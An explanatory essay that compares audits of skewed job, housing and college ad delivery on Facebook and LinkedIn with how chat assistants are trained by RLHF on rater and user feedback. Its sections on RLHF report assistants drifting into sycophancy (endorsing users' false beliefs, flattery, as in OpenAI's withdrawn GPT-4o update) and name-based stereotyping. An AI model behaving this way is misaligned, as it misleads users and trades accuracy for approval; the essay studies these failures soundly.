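# What audits of skewed ad delivery teach about training chat assistants on user feedback

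## How ad platforms and chat assistants learn from user reactions

Online advertising platforms and AI chat assistants both adjust what they show people based on past reactions. Facebook records which users click on which ads and uses that record to choose who sees later ads. The companies behind assistants such as ChatGPT collect judgements of the assistant's answers from hired raters and from ordinary users who tap a thumbs-up or a heart, then train the assistant towards answers that people approve of. Can optimising for people's reactions produce flattery or stereotypes that nobody asked for?

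Ad platforms that learn from user reactions do seem to reproduce stereotypes. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, found that Facebook showed job ads to audiences heavily skewed by sex and race, although the researchers had targeted every ad at the same people. It is less clear whether this result applies to chat assistants, and that depends on how each system works.

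### How an ad reaches its viewers

To place an ad on Facebook or Instagram, both owned by Meta, an advertiser supplies the content, chooses an audience, sets a budget and picks an objective, such as views, clicks or app installs. The advertiser can also set a maximum bid or let the platform bid on its behalf within the budget.

According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, developer documentation updated in June 2026, the platform uses the advertiser's optimisation goal to decide who sees an ad, so an ad optimised for app installs goes to people who are more likely to install the app. An advertiser who chooses clicks because they are easy to count may not realise that the ad will therefore go to people who are more likely to click.

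Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes what the platform does next. When a user scrolls towards an empty ad slot, the system gathers the ads whose audience includes that user and enters them in an auction. For each ad, a machine-learning model uses inputs such as past clicks and app installs to estimate how likely the user is to take the action the advertiser wants. This estimate is the ad's *predicted engagement*, which Meta calls the estimated action rate. The system multiplies it by the bid, factors in an ad quality score, and shows the ad with the highest total value.

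Suppose an employer bids $1 per click on a job ad, and the platform estimates a 3% chance that one user will click and a 2% chance that another will. Ignoring ad quality, the ad is worth 3 cents in the first user's auction and 2 cents in the second's. If the best rival ad is worth 2.5 cents in both auctions, the first user sees the job ad and the second does not, even though the employer targeted both and would have paid the same for a click from either.

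Advertisers control *targeting*, which determines who is eligible to see an ad, while the platform controls *delivery*, which determines which eligible users see it. *Skew* is a difference in group makeup between the people who see an ad and the people eligible to see it. Rules about targeting do not prevent skew that arises in delivery. After a 2019 legal settlement, Meta stopped advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting by age or gender, but its auction still ranks the remaining audience by predicted reaction.

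Skew can have causes other than predicted engagement, which makes auditing harder. Ali and colleagues point out that advertisers compete harder for some users than for others, so an advertiser with a small budget may lose the auctions for expensive users whatever the ad contains. Even when predictions cause the skew, they may be accurate. Meta distinguishes models that over- or underestimate a group's interest from models that detect a real difference in behaviour, and gives the example of women who express less interest in physics careers because they have had fewer role models. Better accuracy would help only with the first problem.

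Targeting and delivery have also become harder to separate since the early audits. Meta's *Advantage+ audience*, a documentation page from June 2026, describes a setting that lets the delivery system search beyond the audience the advertiser suggested. Location, minimum age, language and excluded customer lists still limit the search, and the setting is on by default in several common set-ups. The trade site PPC Land reports that Meta removed advertisers' detailed targeting exclusions in January 2025, and that its automated campaign suite passed an annual revenue run-rate of $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Under such a setting, the platform helps decide who is eligible to see an ad, and an auditor loses part of the fixed baseline for measuring skew.

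### How developers train a chat assistant

Training begins with a *pretrained* or base model, which has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Such a model can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. Developers then train it to imitate examples of good answers, written by people or by existing models, in a step called *supervised fine-tuning*.

Imitation is limited because nobody can write an ideal answer to every request, and there is no formula for a good one. People find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer. Developers collect many of these choices, called *preference data*, and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a request and an answer and returns a number predicting human approval.

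Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the usual mathematics. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to request x. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard choice, the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. An answer that leads by one point should get about 73% of choices, and one that leads by two points should get about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The formula has no term for truth, so truth affects the scores only through the choices people make. If people tend to choose answers that agree with the user, agreement will raise an answer's fitted score.

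The last stage is *reinforcement learning*. The assistant writes answers to a batch of requests, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, training maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new assistant ‖ starting model),

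where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. A larger β weakens the penalty and lets training chase the score further. The whole procedure, from human choices to adjusted assistant, goes by the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

Commercial training combines several rewards, and their relative weights shape the result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the things the company tries to reward: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become too sycophantic.

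### Where the judgements come from

"Human feedback" covers sources that have little in common. Paid annotators compare answers according to written guidelines, so the developer can tell them what to value and check their work. But Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that annotators may not share the priorities of the people who use the product.

Public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena fall somewhere in between. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one. The vote is a proper comparison, but the voters choose to take part, write their own requests and follow no guidelines, and many may not need the answer.

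Ordinary users also give *user feedback signals*, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. These come from people with real needs, but Han and colleagues, who work at Meta, describe them as sparse, binary and occasionally adversarial. Developers can also use behaviour that the user never meant as a rating. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe in *CharacterFlywheel* how Meta trained the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tested a model that predicted whether the user would send another message within ten minutes. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several behaviours over several time horizons, so that developers can see which ones account for a rise in the score.

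The form of a judgement matters, as well as who makes it. When someone compares two answers to the same request, anything the answers share cancels out of the Bradley–Terry difference. This doesn't happen with a thumbs-up, which applies to a single answer. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied a lot between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model trained on those reactions could therefore predict them fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without assessing the answer. The researchers also found that users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, which biased the scores towards long replies and against clarifying questions. Meta kept annotators' comparisons as the main reward for these characters and used user signals to supplement them.

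Ordinary users can compare responses too. OpenAI looks at their side-by-side preferences, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and usage patterns when it tests a new model on a small share of its users. "Trained on user feedback" can therefore mean different things, depending on which signals a developer used and how heavily it weighted them.

### Flattery and stereotyping are different failures

*Sycophancy* here means agreeing with, validating or praising a user when the facts or the user's interests call for correction. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. Most counted overt flattery and unearned praise as sycophancy, but they were split on softened criticism and a deferential tone.

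The disagreement affects which models count as sycophantic. Ye and colleagues compare two benchmarks: SycEval, which tests whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, and ELEPHANT, which measures validation and evasiveness in personal advice. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT. Saying that training made an assistant "more sycophantic" is thus close to useless without naming the test used to measure it.

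One measurable form is *inappropriate agreement*, the failure to challenge a claim that warrants correction. Shapira and colleagues measure something close to it by calculating how often an assistant endorses a false belief conveyed in a request, excluding mistakes it would make without the user's hint. An assistant that carries on without mentioning the user's error is harder to catch. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, only 11 dealt with this behavior, while 44 dealt with assistants that contradict a correct answer to side with the user.

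Warmth alone should not count as sycophancy. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test with three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a self-image; the answer shifts towards the cue; and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. An assistant that comforts a grieving user and gets the facts right is not sycophantic by this test. The third condition matters most, because without it any training that made an assistant friendlier would look like a failure. It also takes the most judgement to apply.

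*Stereotyping* means answering the same request differently based on a stereotype of the user's apparent group. The assistant may infer the group from just a first name, which ChatGPT can store and use in later chats. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), a study by OpenAI, warns that differences linked to users' names could reinforce stereotypes in aggregate even if no single user notices them. Someone who asks for career advice sees only one answer and can't tell how it would have differed under another name.

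Sycophancy and stereotyping can each increase without the other, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other. If an assistant endorsed 10% of false claims from men and from women before an update, and 20% from each group afterward, its sycophancy has doubled but the gap between the groups is still zero. An assistant could also start suggesting nursing to women and engineering to men without becoming more agreeable on average. The two problems can overlap, as when an assistant flatters one group more than another. An auditor needs a standard for what the answer should have been to detect sycophancy, and matched requests that differ only in the user's apparent group to detect stereotyping.

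### The comparison to test

The proposed correspondence pairs predicted engagement with the reward model's score, and the advertiser's neutral intent with the developer's.

| | Ad platform | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Advertiser chooses a broad audience | Developer asks for accurate, even-handed answers |
| Prediction | Chance that this user reacts to this ad | Expected approval of this answer to this request |
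| Step that acts on the prediction | Auction | Reinforcement learning |
| Result that nobody chose | Skew | Drift |

*Drift* is a change in an assistant's behaviour that results from training on a signal and that nobody chose. Showing drift requires evidence that the training caused the behaviour, because the assistant may have been sycophantic before any feedback training. It also requires evidence that nobody chose the change, because a developer may have wanted it.

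The reward model built by Han and colleagues is the closest match to the way ad platforms predict user reactions. It estimates the probability that a user will give a response a heart, which is nearly the same as estimating the probability that a user will click an ad. A reward model fitted to annotators' comparisons is less similar because it predicts approval under the developer's own guidelines.

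Developers differ in what they intend. OpenAI says that its rules of behaviour explicitly discourage sycophancy, so a sycophantic model goes against its stated aim. Nie and colleagues set out to increase engagement with their characters, and they report a rise in the share of responses with positive sentiment, from roughly 45% to 60%, as an improvement. If those characters also became more flattering, it would be harder to argue that the flattery was unintended.

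The parallel may not hold, because an auction determines who sees a finished ad, while training changes the answers. It would hold only if reward models scored flattering or stereotyped answers above better answers to the same request, and assistants trained on those scores then gave more flattering or stereotyped answers.

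## The 2019 audit of Facebook's ad delivery

In March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Facebook, alleging that its ad platform caused breaches of the Fair Housing Act. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery system contributed to discrimination. Outsiders could hardly produce evidence, because only Facebook could see inside its auctions. Ali and colleagues got round this by buying ads as ordinary customers and studying the reports that Facebook gives every advertiser. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, which appeared millions of times.

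### One change at a time

The researchers ran their ads in sets. The ads in each set ran at the same time with the same bidding strategy, and differed only in the feature under test, such as the picture or the budget. If Facebook ignored the picture, ads that differed only in their picture should have reached roughly the same mix of people.

That mix need not be half men and half women, or half Black and half white. Some groups use Facebook more than others, and a list of names may match more accounts in one group than in another. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that Meta matched lists with equal numbers of Black and white people to accounts that were 43% Black and 57% white. An uneven audience for a single ad proves little, so Ali and colleagues claimed racial skew only when ads that ran together, with the same target audience,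 reached different racial mixes.

The researchers ran most of the ads for about six hours, with a budget of $20 a day and the aim of getting clicks on a link. For many of the gender experiments, they generated lists of a million random North American phone numbers, and Facebook matched about 220,000 users to each list. Separate lists kept copies of an ad from bidding against each other. The researchers also repeated some experiments with all adult US users as the audience, to check whether the lists had affected the results.

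Race was harder to measure, because Facebook told advertisers the age, gender and location of the people who saw an ad but not their race. North Carolina's public voter records include race, so the researchers took 400,000 white voters from the media regions around Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham and 400,000 Black voters from other regions, including Charlotte and Greensboro, and uploaded them as one audience. When Facebook reported that someone in Raleigh had seen the ad, that person was almost certainly white, because the audience contained no Black voters from Raleigh. A second audience reversed the pairing so the researchers could check whether a difference came from race or from location.

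The method has some noise because people move house and travel. About 10% of delivery fell outside the chosen regions, and the researchers could not assign a race to those viewers. (The first version of the paper wrongly put this figure at 40–50%.) Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, cut this share to under 1% by using two whole states, Florida and North Carolina. Auditors still needed the workaround five years after the first audit because Meta did not report the race of the people who saw an ad, according to *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024).

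To decide whether two ads had reached different audiences, Ali and colleagues used a standard test for a difference of proportions. Suppose one ad reaches n₁ people, of whom a share p₁ are men, and another reaches n₂ people, of whom a share p₂ are men. If p is the share of men in the two audiences combined, then

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ).

The numerator is the observed gap, and the denominator is the gap that chance typically produces in samples of that size. The researchers called a difference significant if Z was at least 2.576 in either direction, which happens about 1% of the time when there is no real difference. If two ads reached 1,000 people each, with 55% men for one and 45% for the other, Z would be about 4.5. With only 100 people each, the same gap would give a Z of about 1.4, too small to rule out chance.

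### The price of reaching women

The idea that prices alone can skew delivery came from Lambrecht and Tucker's *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019). They advertised information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 191 countries. The ad targeted men and women alike, but Facebook showed it to over 20% more men than women.

Women clicked on the ad more often than men did, 0.167% of the times it appeared compared with 0.131%, so the algorithm had not learned that women were less likely to click, which would have been the obvious explanation for the gap in delivery. The gap was also unrelated to World Bank measures of women's education and employment in each country. If the algorithm had picked up local prejudice, the two might have been related.

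Lambrecht and Tucker then collected the bids that Facebook suggested to advertisers for each group. These averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. Women who clicked on a separate online retailer's ads were more likely than men to put something in their shopping baskets, which may explain the difference. If retailers will pay more to reach women, a careers ad with the same maximum bid for everyone will lose more of the auctions for women. Lambrecht and Tucker call this evidence suggestive because they could not observe the auctions.

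Ali and colleagues tested the idea by running copies of the same ad that differed only in their daily budgets, which were $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. The share of men among the people shown the ad fell from over 55% at very low budgets to under 45% at high ones. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the ad targeted all US users and −0.73 when it targeted the phone-number lists, where −1 would be a perfect downward line.

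Since the ad never changed, its content can't explain the shift. A small budget seems to reach mostly users who are cheap to advertise to, and these are more often men, while a larger budget can reach more women. The experiment doesn't show what each user cost, so the price explanation is an inference, but it fits both studies well.

So a platform could stop predicting engagement and still show job ads to too few women. An auditor who lets budgets vary may also mistake an effect of price for an effect of the platform's predictions. In each later experiment, the researchers therefore gave every ad the same budget and bidding strategy.

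### Changing the picture

The next experiments used two ads that the researchers expected to appeal to different sexes, one for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics. The researchers didn't target either ad by gender. The bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% male on average, and the cosmetics ad's audience was over 90% female.

The researchers stripped both ads down to a link and a blank white image to find out which part caused the skew. The audience was 48% men for the ad linking to bodybuilding.com and 40% men for the ad linking to elle.com, so the destination made some difference. Adding the text and headline changed little, but adding the picture brought back the full skew.

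The researchers also ran ads with mismatched text and pictures, such as the bodybuilding text with the cosmetics picture. Delivery was still skewed, though less strongly, and tended to follow the picture. The skew was present from the start of each run, before many users could have reacted.

In another run, the researchers swapped the pictures in the two original ads after 6 hours and 32 minutes. Within an hour, the gender proportions had reversed. If Facebook had been responding to clicks on these ads, the mix of people clicking should have changed at about the same time, but the researchers found no significant change in the click rates of either men or women.

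This makes it unlikely that clicks on the ads drove the reversal. It doesn't quite rule it out, because a six-hour campaign attracts few clicks and a small change in behaviour would be easy to miss. The click rates also don't show whether Facebook chose a good audience, because only people it had selected could click.

### Pictures that people could not see

The researchers suspected that software was classifying each picture as soon as they uploaded it. To test this, they needed pictures that a computer could read but a person could not.

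The researchers chose five pictures that would stereotypically interest men and five that would stereotypically interest women, and made a copy of each that was 98% transparent. Users saw a white square, but the image file still held the picture. Fully transparent copies would not work because Facebook's system treated them as duplicates and refused them. The researchers ran ads with the ten transparent copies, the ten visible originals and five truly blank images, all with the same headline, text and link.

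People could not tell the transparent pictures apart, but Facebook delivered them differently. When the target audience was all US users, men made up about 60% of those who were shown the masculine pictures and about 45% of those who were shown the feminine ones, whether the pictures were visible or transparent. The difference between the transparent versions had a Z-score over 10. The gap was smaller with the phone-number lists, at roughly 43% against 39%, perhaps because Facebook had fewer users to choose from.

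Users' responses to the ads cannot easily explain this result. A man looking at a white square could not know that the file contained a masculine picture, so he had no reason to treat it differently from any other white square. The researchers also found no detectable difference in delivery between the visible and invisible versions. They concluded that Facebook probably classified images automatically and used the results to steer ads, and that much of the skew came from Facebook's estimate of relevance rather than the ad's performance.

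I think of the remaining gap as one between classification and learning.

The experiment is strong evidence that software analyzed the pictures, but it doesn't show how that software came to associate some of them with men. Piotr Sapiezynski, who co-wrote the audit, told the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch that Facebook was certainly learning from past data. "It predicts that the past will repeat," he said. The most likely source is users' reactions to earlier, similar ads. If so, the skew came partly from earlier clicks on other people's ads. A reward model can affect an assistant in much the same way, because it scores new answers that no user has rated.

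When the researchers asked Facebook to optimize the ads with invisible pictures for clicks, it raised the contrast and made the pictures visible again, so they had to ask it to reach as many people as possible instead. The test therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the estimated chance of a click. Facebook's auction at the time also included a score for how interesting or useful a given user would find an ad, and that score may have contributed to the skew.

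### Jobs and housing

Ali and colleagues advertised lists of the year's best albums. The audience was 80% white for the country list, 13% white for the hip-hop list and 45% white for a general list. The researchers accept that this could be the system working as intended, and few people would object if country music fans saw more ads for country music. Jobs and housing are different because US law prohibits discrimination in how they are advertised.

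The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, from lawyer to janitor, with links to real listings. Each job had five ads, showing either a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no people. All 55 ads ran for 24 hours with the same target audience and bidding strategy.

In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while the audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black. The combined audience for the five janitor ads was over 65% female and over 75% Black.

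Prices alone can't explain these differences. Women may cost more to reach than men, but the lumber ad and the cashier ad ran at the same time and faced the same competitors, so any price difference applied equally to both. If the ads' content had no effect, both should have reached a similar share of women, even if that share was low.

Comparing every pair of jobs takes 55 tests, and with that many, a few may look significant by chance. The researchers therefore divided their 1% threshold by 55, a standard safeguard called the Bonferroni correction. Most of the differences remained significant.

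The housing results were weaker. The researchers advertised cheap and luxury homes, both to rent and to buy, and ran each ad with both versions of the North Carolina audience to cancel out local differences in demand. They found little skew by gender, but the estimated share of white users ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses to buy. This 22-point gap is the evidence of skew. The 27% figure alone is not evidence that Facebook steered luxury rentals towards Black users, because a generic ad that linked to Google reached about as many Black users.

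In April 2019, the news site The Intercept quoted the researchers as saying that some housing ads had reached audiences that were over 85% white. The introduction to the final paper repeats this figure, but the detailed housing results do not support it. Facebook told The Intercept that it had been looking at its delivery system and was exploring more changes.

A European test soon produced similar results for gender. *There are still many questions that are not answered* (Fillis, 2020) describes how the American experiment prompted a journalist at AlgorithmWatch to try the same thing. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* reports that in Germany, Facebook showed an untargeted ad for truck drivers to 4,864 men and 386 women. An ad for child care workers that ran at the same time went to 6,456 women and 258 men, even though it used the masculine form of the job title. The group also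 bought ads on Google, where the differences were smaller and followed no consistent pattern.

### What the audit left open

Ali and colleagues could only describe how Facebook delivered their own ads. Eleven kinds of job and a few housing ads are not a representative sample of the market, and the racial results come from one state. The analysis also treated gender as male or female and race as Black or white, so it would have missed any skew affecting other groups.

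The job ads used stock photographs, which differ in clothing, lighting and background as well as in the people they show, so it was hard to tell which differences affected how Facebook delivered the ads. Kaplan and colleagues therefore generated artificial faces and changed the apparent race, sex or age while keeping the rest of the image as constant as they could. In a general test with these faces, ads showing Black adults reached an audience that was 81% Black on average, compared with 50% for ads showing white adults.

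They then added the faces to ads for the same 11 kinds of job. The audience for a lumber ad was 55% Black when the ad showed a Black man's face and 28% Black when it showed a white man's face. Changing the apparent sex of the face had no consistent effect on the share of women in the audience. Delivery still varied a lot between occupations, which suggests that the 2019 results were not due only to the photographs.

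Facebook's predictions may have been right. Men may be more likely than women to click on an ad for lumber work, and the 2019 audit's design does not rule this out.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) examines an agency's real advertising over 31 weeks. Delivery of the campaign that aimed for the most clicks consistently favoured men, who also clicked at a higher rate, as one would expect if the system were following real behaviour. In a second campaign, which aimed for conversions (the actions an advertiser wants after the click), women had a slightly higher conversion rate, but delivery did not consistently favour them. Even with access to click rates, the researchers could not isolate the cause of the skew in the first campaign.

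Differences in qualifications could also explain the skew. If more men than women hold the licence that a driving job requires, a system that predicts interest might favour men for that reason alone. The 2019 audit did not control for qualifications. The Intercept (2021) reported that a later audit by Korolova's team did, and still found that Facebook skewed job ads by gender.

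## Audits that compared job and college ads in pairs

Suppose 60 of every 100 men in a driving job's target audience hold the required licence, but only 30 of every 100 women do. A platform that showed the ad only to licence holders would reach two men for every woman, even if it ignored sex.

Facebook could use such differences in qualifications as a legal defence. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) explains that Title VII, a US law against employment discrimination, allows job advertisers to prefer people with *bona fide occupational qualifications*, which are those needed to do the job. It is unclear whether Title VII covers ad platforms, but if it does, Facebook could argue that more men saw the lumber ad because more men were qualified for the work.

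### Same requirements, different workforces

Imana and colleagues avoided this problem by advertising two jobs at once, with similar requirements but at companies whose workforces had different ratios of men to women. In the licence example, a second driving job would also require a licence, so a platform that considered only qualifications would again show the ad to two men for every woman. If the second ad reached equal numbers of men and women, the licence could not explain the difference between the two ads.

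Both ads drew on the same pool of people who were in the target audience, qualified for the job and online at the time. An outside auditor can't see what share of that pool is female, but doesn't need to. Call that share o, and let s₁ and s₂ be the shares of women among the people who saw each ad. Without skew, s₁ = s₂ = o. If s₁ and s₂ differ by more than chance would produce, something other than qualifications is affecting delivery. Competition from other advertisers can't explain the gap either, since it affects both ads.

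The researchers expected a gap because a platform may base its predictions on data that reflect who already does each job. They chose three pairs of real vacancies.

| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% women) | Instacart (over 50%) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (roughly 14–19%) | Netflix (35%) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9%) | Reeds Jewelers (62%) |

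Some of these percentages are stand-ins. The sales figures cover US car dealerships and jewellery stores in general, and the Domino's figure comes from a British pay-gap report, although the driving jobs were in North Carolina. Rough figures are enough because the method requires only a clear difference between the two workforces.

The researchers ran the ads on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021. They budgeted $50 for each ad and used neutral pictures such as company logos. They asked both platforms to find people likely to respond, as an employer seeking applicants probably would, and repeated each comparison with three different audiences. Facebook reported the sex of the people who saw each ad. LinkedIn reported only their county, so the researchers adapted the 2019 workaround for inferring race. They uploaded lists of male voters from half of North Carolina's counties and female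 voters from the other half, then inferred viewers' sex from their county.

### Facebook's results and LinkedIn's

On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant skew in the same direction as the gender skew of the existing workforce. Instacart's ad reached a higher share of women than Domino's, Netflix's a higher share than Nvidia's, and the jeweller's a higher share than the car dealer's.

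The gap for the sales jobs was far too large to be due to chance, with Z-scores of 11 or more, where 1.96 was the threshold for statistical significance. Every ad in the study appeared at least 340 times, and many appeared several thousand times. If two ads appeared 3,000 times each to audiences that were about half female, a Z-score of 11 would mean that the female share of their audiences differed by about 14 percentage points.

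These Z-scores may be somewhat too high, because the researchers counted appearances and the formula treats each one as independent, but the same person may see an ad twice. Only Facebook could check how often that happened. But only a lot of repeat viewing would bring a score of 11 below 1.96.

On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant skew. With one of the three audiences, women made up 49% of the 474 viewers whose sex the researchers could infer for Domino's, and 54% of 426 for Instacart. The share was about 53% for both Nvidia and Netflix, with roughly 500 such viewers each. Results for the sales jobs went against the stereotype, with women making up 52% of 305 viewers for the car dealer and 46% of 358 for the jeweller.

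The ninth comparison, also for the sales jobs, only just passed the threshold, with a Z-score of 2.15. If there were no skew, nine independent tests would still have about a 37% chance of producing at least one result past the threshold. The researchers call the direction of this result the opposite of what they expected, but they also report that more women saw the jeweller's ad, which is what they had predicted.

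LinkedIn could still have a smaller skew that the audit missed. With about 450 identifiable viewers for each ad, a gap would have to reach roughly 6.5 points to be statistically significant. LinkedIn also hid the location of viewers in counties where very few people saw an ad, so the researchers could not infer the sex of 31–44% of viewers. The audit would probably still have detected a 14-point gap.

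LinkedIn's ads all had generic headlines, while Facebook's ads for drivers and sales associates used phrases adapted from the job descriptions. To check whether this slight difference in wording mattered, the researchers also ran the software engineering ads on Facebook with generic headlines and got similar results.

I think the LinkedIn result is more useful than the Facebook one to people designing such a system. LinkedIn also used predicted performance to rank ads, and the researchers had asked it to find the people most likely to view or click on them. Skew as large as Facebook's therefore seems to depend on a platform's design and data, and isn't an inevitable result of predicting engagement. The audit doesn't show which part of LinkedIn's design made the difference. LinkedIn had built fairness measures into some of its recommendation systems, but the researchers knew of no public claim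 that it had done so for ads. Its users' work histories may also have given it better information about who would want a job.

Facebook's own choices produced some of the skew, so it can't be explained entirely by employers asking for people likely to respond to their ads. Imana and colleagues tested this by running the Facebook ads again with the aim of reaching as many people as possible. The gap shrank for all three kinds of job, which suggests that asking for responses probably made the skew worse, but seven of the nine comparisons still showed significant skew.

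### For-profit and public colleges

The same three researchers later adapted the method to race in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*. For-profit colleges in the US have historically aimed their advertising disproportionately at racial minorities, and 25% of their students are Black, compared with 14% at public colleges. If Meta's system had learned from that history, it might show a for-profit college's ad to a larger share of Black users, even when the college targeted everyone equally.

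For a fair comparison, the researchers needed colleges that the same people could attend. They looked for colleges that admitted roughly half or more of their applicants, so that differences in school results would matter less, and that offered part-time online degrees, so that distance would matter less. Each college also had at least 5,000 students and advertised on Meta, so the platform had data about it. Three for-profit and nine public colleges met these conditions. The researchers ranked the for-profit colleges by how far Black students outnumbered white students, ranked the public ones by the reverse, and paired them from the top. One pair was Strayer University, where 79% of students were Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% were.

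The researchers ran the ads between April 2023 and April 2024. The headlines were the same except for the college's name, and each ad showed a picture of a campus or logo. Each pair ran with two audiences, which reversed the regions used to infer race. The researchers then repeated the experiment with ads the colleges had used themselves, choosing one that showed a Black person's face for each for-profit college and a white person's face for each public college.

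The table gives the for-profit ad's share of Black viewers minus the public ad's share, in percentage points, for each of the two audiences.

| For-profit and public college | Neutral ads | Realistic ads |
|---|---|---|
| Strayer and Colorado State | 6 and 7 | 10 and 11 |
| American InterContinental and Fort Hays State | 3 and 2 | 12 and 13 |
| Monroe and Arizona State | 4 and 5 | 9 and 12 |

Each ad reached between about 1,550 and 2,210 people whose race the researchers could infer. With neutral ads, all six gaps were in the same direction and five were statistically significant. The researchers used a Z-score threshold of 1.64, rather than the 1.96 used in their job-ad audit, because they were testing for skew in only one direction. The same five gaps would also have passed 1.96. With realistic ads, all six gaps were significant by a wide margin.

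The neutral ads provide cleaner evidence about Meta's system. Kaplan and colleagues had already shown that a face in an ad affects who sees it, so the larger gaps for the realistic ads combine the effects of the college and the picture. The realistic ads better show what happens in practice, where a college picks the photograph and the platform responds to it.

A further test used ads for DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three for-profit colleges that had faced lawsuits or fines over deceptive marketing. The gap was significant for two of the three pairs. In one run, Black users made up 52% of the audience for DeVry's ad and 44% for Colorado State's. Here, skew means Black users see more ads for colleges that may leave them worse off, so an auditor who checked only whether a group was missing out on ads would overlook the harm.

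Meta had started correcting its ad delivery in 2023, after a legal settlement over housing ads. The correction covered only housing, job and credit ads, not college ads, although US law also prohibits racial discrimination by schools that receive federal funding.

### Choosing what to hold equal

The pairs work because the factors that could legitimately explain a difference in delivery are the same for both ads. An auditor must therefore decide beforehand which factors are legitimate, and can't determine this from delivery figures.

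Interest is the hardest case because two jobs with the same requirements can still appeal to different people. Imana and colleagues don't accept interest as a defence of skewed delivery, even if following it brings the platform more clicks, because interest is not a qualification. Their audit rules out qualifications as the explanation for the skew, but someone who thinks a platform should follow people's interests could accept all its measurements and still see nothing wrong.

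The matching is also only approximate. An engineering job at a chip maker may call for different skills from one at a streaming service. The colleges differed in selectivity, with Monroe admitting 49% of applicants and Arizona State 73%. Black users may also have been more familiar with some of the for-profit colleges, or known people who had attended them. The researchers tried to limit this by advertising in a state with no particular tie to the colleges and by avoiding elite ones. Any one pair could mislead, but imperfect matches are unlikely to have pushed all three job pairs and all three college pairs in the predicted direction.

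Auditors of chat assistants can apply the same principle by keeping a request identical and changing only the user's apparent group.

### The Dutch and French decisions

Two European equality bodies ruled against Facebook's job ads in 2025 based on simpler evidence. The campaign group Global Witness had placed ads for real jobs in six countries, including the Netherlands and France, in 2022 and 2023. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men received 90.9% of the ads for jobs men usually do, such as mechanic, and women received 78.6% of the ads for jobs women usually do, such as preschool teacher.

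These jobs require different training, so the figures don't settle the objection that Imana and colleagues set out to answer. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights could still rule against Meta because it placed the burden of rebuttal on the company. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* is an account of the ruling by Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants. The Institute held that Global Witness's research established a presumption of *indirect discrimination*, in which an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one group, and that Meta had failed to rebut it.

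On 18 February 2025, the Institute ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Dutch users, and that it had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it found. Dotto, in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, quotes the Institute's finding that Meta acknowledged gender could be part of the algorithm and had not refuted that this could promote stereotyping. The ruling is not legally binding, but a court hearing the case would have to consider it.

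I think this division of work is sensible. An outside group can measure who sees an ad but can't check every user's qualifications, while Meta can look inside its own system for an innocent explanation for a skew.

On 10 October 2025, France's Défenseur des Droits, an independent rights watchdog, similarly found that Facebook's system treated users differently because of their gender, which amounted to indirect sex discrimination. The decision followed complaints that also arose from Global Witness's investigation. NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* reports that the watchdog recommended measures to make job ads non-discriminatory and gave Meta three months to describe what it would do. Meta said it disagreed with the decision and was assessing its options.

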